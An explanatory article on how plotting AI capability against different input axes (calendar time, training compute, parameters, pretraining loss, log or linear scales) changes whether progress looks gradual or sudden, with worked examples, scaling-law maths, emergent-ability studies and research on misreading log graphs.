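# How the choice of input axis changes how sudden AI progress looks

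## What is an input axis, and what does "sudden" mean on one?

People who study AI progress often plot it as a capability curve. The vertical axis shows some measure of what AI systems can do, such as the share of questions a system gets right on a benchmark (a standard test). The horizontal axis, called the input axis, shows either something that went into building the systems, such as computing power, money or research labour, or the date. The choice of input axis matters to a long-running dispute over whether AI progress is gradual or sudden, because progress across the same systems, with the same scores, can look gradual on one input axis and sudden on another.

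In a made-up example, a developer releases one language model a year for five years and gives each model the same test. The third column lists training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score | Points gained in the past year | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute |
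|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | 1 × 10²² | 20 | – | – |
| B | Year 2 | 2 × 10²² | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| C | Year 3 | 4 × 10²² | 26 | 3 | 10 |
| D | Year 4 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 46 | 20 | 10 |
| E | Year 5 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 49 | 3 | 10 |

Plotted against the date, scores rise by 20 points in year 4 and by 3 points in every other year. Plotted against compute, they rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase, including in year 4. The developer multiplied its compute by 100 that year but only doubled it in each of the other years. The way an input grows over calendar time is called its input path, and in this example it accounts for the whole jump in year 4.

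The same may have happened with Anthropic's Mythos model, which looked like the start of an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed an unusually large increase in training compute among the possible explanations. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger. Todd wrote that such an increase brings future capabilities forward, but that the developer cannot keep it up.

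### What the horizontal axis can count

One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, in the definition that Our World in Data gives. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets. Training tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model reads during training. A rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that keeps a large database of AI models, ties the three together:

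training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the network takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Because training compute depends on the product of parameters and training tokens, two models can use the same compute and differ in both. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP each. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion, so the rule of thumb implies roughly 300 billion training tokens for Gopher and 1.2 trillion for Chinchilla. The two models sit at the same point on a compute axis, but Gopher's value is four times Chinchilla's on a parameter axis and about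 a quarter of it on a token axis.

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and a model's position on the compute axis can be quite uncertain. Epoch AI considers its most confident figures accurate to within a factor of 3, and its speculative ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of 31.

Training compute covers training runs that end in a model. Research compute also includes experiments, but not the computing that serves users. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload so that they can disclose research compute separately from the computing that serves users. Dollar figures are similarly ambiguous. Epoch's headline cost figure is the implied cost of the training run, not a company's total research spending, according to the *Data Dictionary* of a project that reuses the figure.

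Research effort is the labour that goes into improving AI and, on some definitions, the experiments too. Analysts count it per year or as a running total. It is probably the hardest of these inputs to count, and it is harder now that AI systems do part of the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of how much of its research and development AI performs.

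Calendar time usually means a model's release date. Unlike the other inputs, it isn't a resource developers use to improve a model, and all the others change as it passes.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that developers held back from training, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of such probabilities. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 contributes 1.39. Cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity are other names for the same number.

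Loss is a result of training, so it can go on the vertical axis, but it can also go on the horizontal one. Wei and colleagues plot some abilities against loss, which places models side by side if they predict text equally well, however much compute each of them took. Loss is an incomplete summary of a model because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads OpenAI's published figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later stages of training brought a great deal of progress in that time.

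### Log axes, scaling laws and effective compute

Training compute varies so much between models that an ordinary axis is nearly useless for it. Most plots use a log axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so going from 10 to 100 takes as much room as going from 100 to 1,000. The next table shows where four real models from Wei and colleagues' list fall on an ordinary axis one metre long and on a log axis.

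| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Position on a one-metre ordinary axis | Position on a log axis (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.04 mm | 19.9 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 9 mm | 22.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12 cm | 23.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 m | 24.4 |

On the ordinary axis, the two smallest models are within a centimetre of each other, even though one took about 260 times as much compute as the other. The five invented models gain 10 points per tenfold increase, which appears as a straight line on a log axis and a steadily flattening curve on an ordinary one.

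Log axes are also the natural home of scaling laws. A scaling law, in the sense that matters most here, is the finding that pretraining loss falls as a power of compute:

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. If b were 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%, whether the increase was from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. With both axes logarithmic the law is a straight line. Wei and colleagues cite work in which curves of this kind hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, that is, over a range of more than ten million to one.

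A scaling law holds for one way of building models, and developers keep finding better ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic progress as improvement in methods and data that lowers the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Effective compute includes this progress by multiplying training compute by a factor that reflects better methods. In an example from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a developer triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency in a year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9), which is twice as far as ninefold growth on a log axis.

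Two measures often appear on the vertical axis. The first is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unaided, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The second is the capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks, and models score higher by doing better on the harder ones.

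### Jumps, steep rises and trend breaks

"Sudden" has at least three meanings in arguments about these curves, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A jump is a point where the curve moves from one value to a higher one without taking any value in between. Jumps are easy to find when scores are plotted against time, because the best publicly available score changes only when somebody releases a model. The plot is a staircase, and every release that sets a record is a small jump. Analysts can draw the staircase or join its corners with sloping lines, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does the analysis both ways to check that the choice does not change the result. A jump is much harder to establish when scores are plotted against compute. Models C and D in the invented example are 20 points apart, but nobody trained a model with an amount of compute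 between theirs. To show a jump, the developer would have to train several such models and find that none of them scored between 26 and 46.

A steep rise is continuous but rapid, and its steepness depends on the axis. One way to put a number on it is the transition width, the amount of input (or time) that separates 10% from 90% success. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a model's general capability:

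score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (no longer compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that differs between benchmarks, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The transition width is about 4.4/α, so scores on a benchmark with a slope of 4 would rise from 10% to 90% over 1.1 units of capability. That is close to the distance on the same scale between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out almost two and a half years apart. Whether 1.1 units counts as steep depends on the comparison. On the ECI, Epoch AI finds that scores on some benchmarks rise sharply with a small gain in capability, while scores on others rise over a much wider range.

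A trend break is a lasting change in the slope of a curve. The curve doesn't have to jump, and the change may not be visible on the day it happens. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on held-back text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The chart's horizontal axis is the date, so the chart alone can't distinguish a change in how much a given amount of compute lowers log-perplexity from a change in how fast OpenAI added compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The break may also be less sharp than it looks. thezvi doubts that it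 is an artefact of measurement, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is worried that it is, and that OpenAI admits the held-back data set is small.

False trend breaks are also easy to find. Ho and colleagues tested a method that fits two straight lines to a capability curve and flags an acceleration when the second is sufficiently steeper than the first. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method flagged one 38% of the time on average. Conversely, analysts can miss a continuous acceleration if they keep updating the trend they compare new models against, because the acceleration makes that trend steeper too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore recommends a reference period with fixed dates.

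One event can be sudden in more than one way. Epoch AI examined four measures in April 2026. On three of them, reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, brought both a one-time jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Both findings describe performance plotted against date.

### Speed and evenness

Debates about AI "takeoff" (the transition to systems far more capable than people) often confuse the speed of progress with its evenness. Speed is the amount of capability gained per year. Evenness depends on the size of the steps from one system to the next.

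Imagine two histories of AI progress. In the first, the best test score climbs from 20 to 80 in six months, one point at a time. In the second, it rises from 20 to 25 over nineteen years, and in the twentieth year a single new system scores 80. Progress in the first history is forty times faster and perfectly even. It includes a system that scores 50, even if that is the best score for only a few days. The second history never has such a system, so nobody can study what one does before a much stronger one arrives.

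Measuring how fast AI progresses requires dates. To judge how evenly it progresses, one can ignore the dates, list the systems in order of capability and look at the gaps between them. How even those gaps look depends on the vertical scale. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark and its successors score 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains are 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress seems to be tapering off. On the logistic scale that Ho and colleagues use, the three steps are about the same size, because the questions a model must get right to go from 88% to 95% are harder than most.

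Evenness also depends on whose systems are on the list. OpenAI's chart of log-perplexity includes an unreleased internal model, and thezvi notes a further gap between that model and the newest public one. If a developer trains ten successively better models and releases only the last, it has ten small steps to learn from, while its customers have only one large step.

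## How does changing the axis change the shape of a curve?

Suppose a model's test score depends only on its training compute, x. Let the curve f(x) give the score, and let the input path x(t) give the compute developers use at date t. The score at date t is then f(x(t)). A plot of the score against compute shows f itself, while a plot against the date shows f with some parts of the horizontal axis stretched and others squeezed by the input path.

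### The chain rule

The chain rule of calculus connects the slopes of the two plots. For compute in tenfold increases, the rule is:

points gained per year = points gained per tenfold increase × tenfold increases per year

If y is the score, x is the input and t is time, then dy/dt = (dy/d log x) × (d log x/dt). The first factor is the slope of f per tenfold increase in input, and the second is the growth rate along the input path.

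In the invented example, scores always rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute about doubled in an ordinary year (0.3 tenfold increases) and grew 100-fold in year 4 (two tenfold increases), so scores rose by 3 and 20 points. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 tenfold increases. At that rate, scores on a test with the same slope would rise by 7 points a year.

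The slope also depends on which input is on the axis. According to the dashboard, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 tenfold increases. The score has therefore risen 35 points per tenfold increase in chip sales, compared with 20 per tenfold increase in training compute. Neither figure isolates the effect of compute, because methods also improved over those years. If the score depends on methods too, the chain rule needs another term for the points that better methods would have added at constant compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a similar rule for METR's time horizon, with separate growth rates for training compute and algorithms.

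### Does exponential growth make progress look abrupt?

If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so a curve has the same shape whether it is plotted against log compute or the date. Only the labels on the horizontal axis differ. If compute grows fivefold a year, for example, any two marks a factor of ten apart, such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, become dates 1.4 years apart. A common argument is that progress that is gradual in compute will look sudden in time because compute grows exponentially. This is wrong for most of the plots people draw, because they already use log compute.

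Applying the chain rule twice gives the same result for curvature:

d²y/dt² = f″ × g² + f′ × dg/dt

Here g is the growth rate of the input, and f′ and f″ are the slope and curvature of the score against log compute. When growth is constant, dg/dt is zero. Since g² is positive, the score then accelerates in time exactly where it accelerates in log compute. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' statement that benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-curve both as compute scales up and over time.

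For a curve to look more abrupt in time than it does in compute, at least one of these has to be true:

- Compute grows fast by human standards. The shape is the same on both axes, but a rise that takes up a modest stretch of a log axis may be over in a year, which is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or train a doctor.
- The growth rate changes, as it did in year 4 of the invented example.
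- The curve was smooth in raw compute. If a score is proportional to raw compute and compute grows fivefold a year, the score also grows fivefold a year, and four-fifths of everything gained so far always dates from the latest year. The common argument is correct for curves like this.
- Models are few and far apart, so that two neighbouring releases sit on opposite sides of a rise.

*Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, also concerns the difference between raw and log compute. OpenAI introduced its o1 model with charts of accuracy against compute on a log axis. The points lie roughly on straight lines, which look like healthy progress, but the essay objects that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute, and therefore cost. The objection is right about the return on additional spending, but it doesn't follow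 that progress will slow down over the years. If compute keeps multiplying at a steady rate, a straight line on the log axis means steady progress in calendar time.

### An S-curve worked through

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, review earlier work that found benchmark scores to be S-shaped in log compute. A simple curve of this kind is

y = 1/(1 + (x₀/x)ᵏ)

where y is the share of questions a model gets right, x₀ is the compute at which it gets half of them right, and k sets the steepness. This is the logistic function of the previous section with log compute as its input.

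The score reaches 10% at x = x₀/9^(1/k), where (x₀/x)ᵏ = 9, and 90% at x = x₀ × 9^(1/k), where (x₀/x)ᵏ = 1/9. Rising from 10% to 90% therefore takes 81^(1/k) times as much compute. If compute grows by a factor of G every year, the rise takes ln 81/(k × ln G) years, or about 4.4/(k × ln G).

| Steepness k | Compute needed to go from 10% to 90% | Years at 4.5-fold annual growth | Years at 1.5-fold annual growth | Scores before and after a tenfold step centred on x₀ |
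|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81-fold | 2.9 | 10.8 | 24% and 76% |
| 2 | 9-fold | 1.5 | 5.4 | 9% and 91% |
| 4 | 3-fold | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1% and 99% |

Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year is within the 4- to 6-fold range that Epoch AI gives for frontier language models since 2020. Forethought estimates that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so a developer on a fixed budget would get growth close to 1.5-fold.

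An ability with k = 1 needs 81 times the compute to go from 10% to 90%, which most people would call gradual. At the faster growth rate, that rise takes under three years. An ability with k = 4 needs only three times the compute, so its rise looks almost vertical on a log axis that covers many powers of ten. At the slower growth rate, that rise takes 2.7 years. Plotted against time at these rates, the two abilities would look almost equally sudden.

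The last column of the table shows what happens when models are far apart. Suppose a developer trains one model with x₀/√10 and the next with x₀ × √10, ten times as much. With k = 1, the first scores 24% and the second 76%. The curve rises gradually between them, but anyone looking at only the two results sees a failing model followed by a good one. The size of the step depends on k and on where the two models fall on the curve, not on when they were released. Models trained with x₀ and 10x₀, for example, would score 50% and 91%.

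Some measured curves are steeper than the k = 1 curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted the same S-curve, with an adjustable floor and ceiling, to reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-back problems. In their largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time closely predicted the next 50,000. They report exponents of 2.01 and 1.77 for two versions of the method that differ in one component, so a run needs 9 to 12 times the compute to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual gain.

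Developers have taken steps of about that size between successive models. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. A tenfold step centred on the middle of one of their curves would cover roughly four-fifths of the total gain. This is only an illustration, because the fits describe single runs with one model and one set of problems, and nobody outside OpenAI knows where o1 and o3 fall on a comparable curve.

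Such a curve can be hard to recognize as an S. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau in reinforcement learning usually comes so late that most developers run out of compute first. Over the range covered by the paper's experiments, an S-curve and a straight line in log compute both fit very well, with an average R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.99. The two differ mainly in their predictions beyond that range.

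On a raw compute axis, the curve with k = 1 is y = x/(x + x₀), which is steepest at the start and flattens after that. The first x₀ of compute brings the score to 50%, the second adds 17 points and the third adds 8. Someone looking at this plot would say progress was fast at first and then disappointing. On a log axis, the same scores form an S-shape, which starts slowly, speeds up until 50% and then slows down again.

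### What survives a change of axis

Changing the axis relabels the points along it. Some changes are continuous and keep the points in the same order, so they open no gaps and close none. Switching from raw compute to log compute is one such change, and so is switching from compute to date if compute grows smoothly without ever pausing.

Changing the axis keeps the models in the same order. If one model has more compute and a higher score than another, it is still further to the right and higher up on the new plot. Stretching the axis also can't remove a jump or create one in a curve that had none. If a score jumps from 20% to 60% at an exact amount of compute, it makes the same jump at the corresponding date, with no model at 40% in between. Plateaus stay flat, and the curve reaches the same maximum height.

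Changing the axis changes a curve's slope and curvature, so whether the curve is accelerating at a given point depends on the axis. So does the location of the inflection point, where a curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The logistic curve with k = 4 has its inflection at a score of 50% on a log axis, but at 37.5% on a raw one.

Fogelson and colleagues use a formula whose curve differs far more between the two axes. They assume that a model answers a question correctly only if it gets every token of the answer right, and that its loss falls as a power of compute. Accuracy then follows a very gradual S-curve against raw compute and a more abrupt one against log compute. They estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. With the exponent implied by that estimate, the inflection point is at a score of 37% on the log axis and below 0.1% on the raw axis.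 Progress is therefore slowing along practically all of the visible curve on the raw axis.

An analyst can draw any continuous, steadily rising curve as a straight line by spacing the marks on the horizontal axis according to the scores. For the logistic curve with k = 1, compute of x₀/9, x₀/4, 3x₀/7, 2x₀/3 and x₀ yields scores of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, so spacing those amounts of compute equally makes the line straight. This method straightens any such curve, so the line's straightness is not evidence about AI. Smoothness on an axis is therefore evidence only if there was a reason to choose that axis before seeing the results. The scaling law for loss provides such a reason for log compute.

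Researchers have the same freedom in choosing the vertical axis. Fogelson and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a measure because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the distances between scores to be meaningful. Such a measure can support a claim about which model is better, but it isn't enough on its own to support a claim that one gap between scores is larger than another.

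Real input paths are often discontinuous. If developers skip a range of compute, even a smooth f produces a jump on the time axis. A jump in f also appears on the time axis, on the day that compute passes the critical amount. A jump on the time axis is therefore weaker evidence than one on the compute axis, because either f or the input path could have caused it. Compute can also stay the same or fall from one model to the next. If developers improve their methods while using the same compute, the models form a vertical line when plotted against compute, and if a later model does better with less compute, the curve doubles back.

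Averaging over many tasks can smooth out a jump that no change of axis would remove. In *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, the input is the number of hours an AI agent works on a task. The team ran five models three times on each of 134 tasks, for at least 12 hours per run, and recorded the best score so far. Scores on single tasks showed long plateaus, abrupt breakthroughs and steady climbs. The average over all the tasks closely follows an S-curve in the logarithm of time (R² = 0.998), and the fit improves as more tasks are averaged. A smooth benchmark average is therefore compatible with sudden progress on many of its tasks, whichever axis is used.

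### Where a trend break comes from

In calendar time, a score's slope is the slope of f multiplied by the growth rate of the input, plus whatever better methods add. A change in any of these three can cause a trend break. Plotting the same models against log compute helps separate these causes. If the break disappears, a change in the growth rate of compute caused it. If it remains, each tenfold increase in compute now adds more or less to the score than before, which may be because developers changed methods or because f bends there.

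Some breaks of the first sort are foreseeable. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. The trend would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. An ability with k = 1 would then take 3.5 years to go from 10% to 90%, up from 2.7. Progress would visibly slow on a plot against the date, even though each tenfold increase in compute still had the same effect as before. Developers may avoid this by adding chips faster.

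The test requires compute figures that outsiders often lack, and it works best when only one thing changes at a time. Epoch AI acknowledges that when reasoning models appeared, developers increased both reinforcement learning and the compute models use to answer questions within a few months. Todd lists both the larger training run and more productive research at Anthropic as possible explanations for the apparent speed-up around Mythos.

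When compute figures are missing, one option is to plot one capability against another, which removes the input axis. If two scores, y and z, both depend on compute, each amount of compute gives one point on a plot of y against z. The slope of that plot is the slope of y against log compute divided by the slope of z against log compute. The growth rate of compute multiplies both scores' rates of change over time, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. A developer that suddenly doubles its rate of scaling therefore moves along the same curve faster without changing its shape, and the plot doesn't show how quickly the scores rose.

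*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) plots accuracy on a benchmark against how badly the model predicts the benchmark's own text, in bits per byte. The points follow an S-curve even though neither axis is compute. However, each combination of benchmark and training data set needed its own curve, because the relation between loss and accuracy varied considerably with the data. Differences between models other than compute therefore still affect the plot.

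Comparing capabilities can also help to explain a trend break. Epoch AI examined four measures in April 2026, and all of them accelerated except the one based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. If faster growth in compute alone had caused the break, we would expect this measure to have accelerated too, unless it was levelling off. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on situations like the one in WeirdML V2. If so, the break came at least partly from a change in training that helped with some tasks more than others.

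### How people read log axes

Nearly all of these plots have at least one log axis, and several experiments suggest that many people misread log axes, including people who use them at work.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of total COVID-19 deaths in the United States up to 18 April 2020. They randomly assigned each person to see the same data on either an ordinary or a log vertical axis, and asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. According to the researchers' own summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% answered correctly with the ordinary axis and 41% with the log axis, which is worse than tossing a coin. They also asked a similar question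 about an invented infection, so that nobody could answer from memory of the news. The gap was wider there, with about 92% correct on the ordinary axis and 10% on the log axis, according to their regression estimates.

The participants also predicted the number of deaths a week later. The log-axis group predicted 71,250 on average and the ordinary-axis group 63,429; the true figure was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident. The log group expected more deaths but said they were less worried about the health crisis. Romano and colleagues think this may be because the curve flattens on a log axis, which makes the worst look nearly over. They also cite a Canadian study that found no effect of the scale on respondents, so the axis's effect on attitudes is less certain than its effect on how well people read the graph.

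People sometimes predict growth more accurately from a graph with a log axis. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. The volunteers, who had received a short briefing on log scales, underestimated growth most when the vertical axis was linear and left room for a larger outbreak. Their estimates were much closer with a log axis, and about right for the slowest of the five epidemics.

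Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tried to explain the conflicting results by separating description from prediction. They tested 95 students on invented case counts for three countries. When students were asked in which of two periods cases had grown more, 95% were right with an ordinary axis and 42% with a log axis. When they were asked which of two other countries an outbreak was likely to resemble, 60% were right with an ordinary axis and 96% with a log axis. A short lesson reduced errors on both axes. In all three studies, people predicted higher numbers from log axes than from ordinary ones. Whether that made their predictions better depended on how fast the real or simulated epidemic kept growing.

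Readers of compute plots can make one of the same mistakes as the students. Asked for the value halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis, many students said 500, when the closest option was 300. A model plotted halfway between the marks for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP used about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a reader who treated the axis as linear would estimate 5.5 × 10²⁴.

Scientific training seems to offer limited protection against misreading log axes. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of members of the Ecological Society of America, which received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Each ecologist was randomly assigned graphs with either two ordinary axes or two log axes. On the overall measure, 93% interpreted the ordinary graphs correctly and 56% the log graphs. On one item,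 the figures were 86% and 9%.

*Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), a conference abstract with earlier figures from the survey, reports how well respondents read graphs of rabbit and chipmunk populations at different distances from the edge of a habitat. On either kind of axis, 98% to 99% could tell whether a population rose or fell. But only 32% could tell which population changed more steeply when the axes were logarithmic, compared with 86% when they were ordinary. For whether the change was accelerating, the figures were 30% and 91%. A log axis keeps the direction of a curve but changes its steepness and acceleration, and many respondents apparently took the shape on the page for the shape in ordinary units.

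The ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them, according to *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Menge's account of the project. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its log axes, taking distances of 1 to 100 metres for 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰ metres. Menge writes that the team wanted to test graphs with only one log axis but had to limit the number of conditions. The COVID-19 experiments used a vertical log axis, so none of these studies tested the format of most compute plots, which have a log horizontal axis and a linear vertical axis.

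## Do sudden abilities in language models survive a change from parameters to compute to loss?

Changing the input axis from parameters to compute, or from compute to pretraining loss, can reorder the models along it, whereas changing from raw compute to log compute only alters the spacing between them. For example, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla are at about the same point on a compute axis but far apart on a parameter axis. A rise that looks sudden on one of these axes may therefore not look sudden on another. The best-known cases to test are the "emergent abilities" of language models.

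In their 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance as models scale up, then rise well above it past some point. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the model with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also helped only in larger models. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

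### Why parameters and compute gave the same picture

Wei and colleagues plotted most of these abilities against training compute and then again against parameters. The curves had similar shapes, which might seem to confirm the finding. In fact the second plot adds very little. Many developers at the time trained every model in a family on the same number of tokens, and compute is then proportional to parameters, as the survey's own figures show:

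| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Increase in parameters | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 175 billion, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 280 billion, 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 39-fold | 38-fold |
| PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.7-fold | 8.6-fold |

On a log axis, multiplying every value by the same constant shifts all the points by the same distance. The two plots for a model family therefore have the same shape and differ only in the numbers on the horizontal axis.

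The parameter and compute axes give different results when developers change the number of tokens per parameter, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. According to the survey, GPT-3 rose above chance on MMLU at 175 billion parameters, Gopher at 280 billion and Chinchilla at 70 billion. Chinchilla therefore seems to have acquired the ability early on a parameter axis, but not on a compute axis, where all three models lie between 3.1 × 10²³ and 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the three results cover different numbers of MMLU subjects and each figure is the size of a model that succeeded, not the exact point where success began.

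Mixture-of-experts models also separate parameters from compute, because they send each token through only some of their parameters. They therefore have more parameters for a given amount of compute than ordinary ("dense") models. For example, a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion of them on each token would take about as much compute to train as a dense model with 40 billion, given the same text. Anyone who says that an ability appears at 100 billion parameters would therefore have to specify whether they mean total parameters or those used on each token.

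Different models also gain the same ability at different amounts of compute. Google's LaMDA rose above chance on the arithmetic test at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times the GPT-3 figure on both axes. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, later beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. Wei and colleagues had already written that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data could lower it.

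Many of these rises are also less sharp than they look on either axis, because there were so few models. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at their largest sizes. PaLM did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, after a step up from 62 billion that took almost nine times the compute. An S-curve with k = 2 in the previous section rises from 10% to 90% over a ninefold increase in the input, so we would expect the Word in Context result whether the ability jumped or followed a fairly ordinary S-curve.

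A separate dispute concerns the vertical axis. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers produce the sudden rise by choosing a nonlinear or all-or-nothing score. If an answer is five tokens long and only a perfect answer counts, improving accuracy on each token from 50% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 59%. Wei and colleagues had already granted part of this, having found that on six tasks, small models that scored near chance were assigning more and more probability to the right answers. But they also saw sudden rises on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be perfectly right.

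### Against loss, the sizes merge but some thresholds stay

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested both axes in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, and gave every copy 12 tests in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same training text, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and architecture.

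When Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points for models of different sizes fell on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, models of every size scored about the same on TriviaQA, a trivia test. The larger models' only advantage was that they reached a given loss after training on less text. Du and colleagues then read figures for Meta's LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters, off published charts, and most of those points also followed a common trend. Points from early in the largest model's training did not, which they suspect may be due to smoothing in the original charts.

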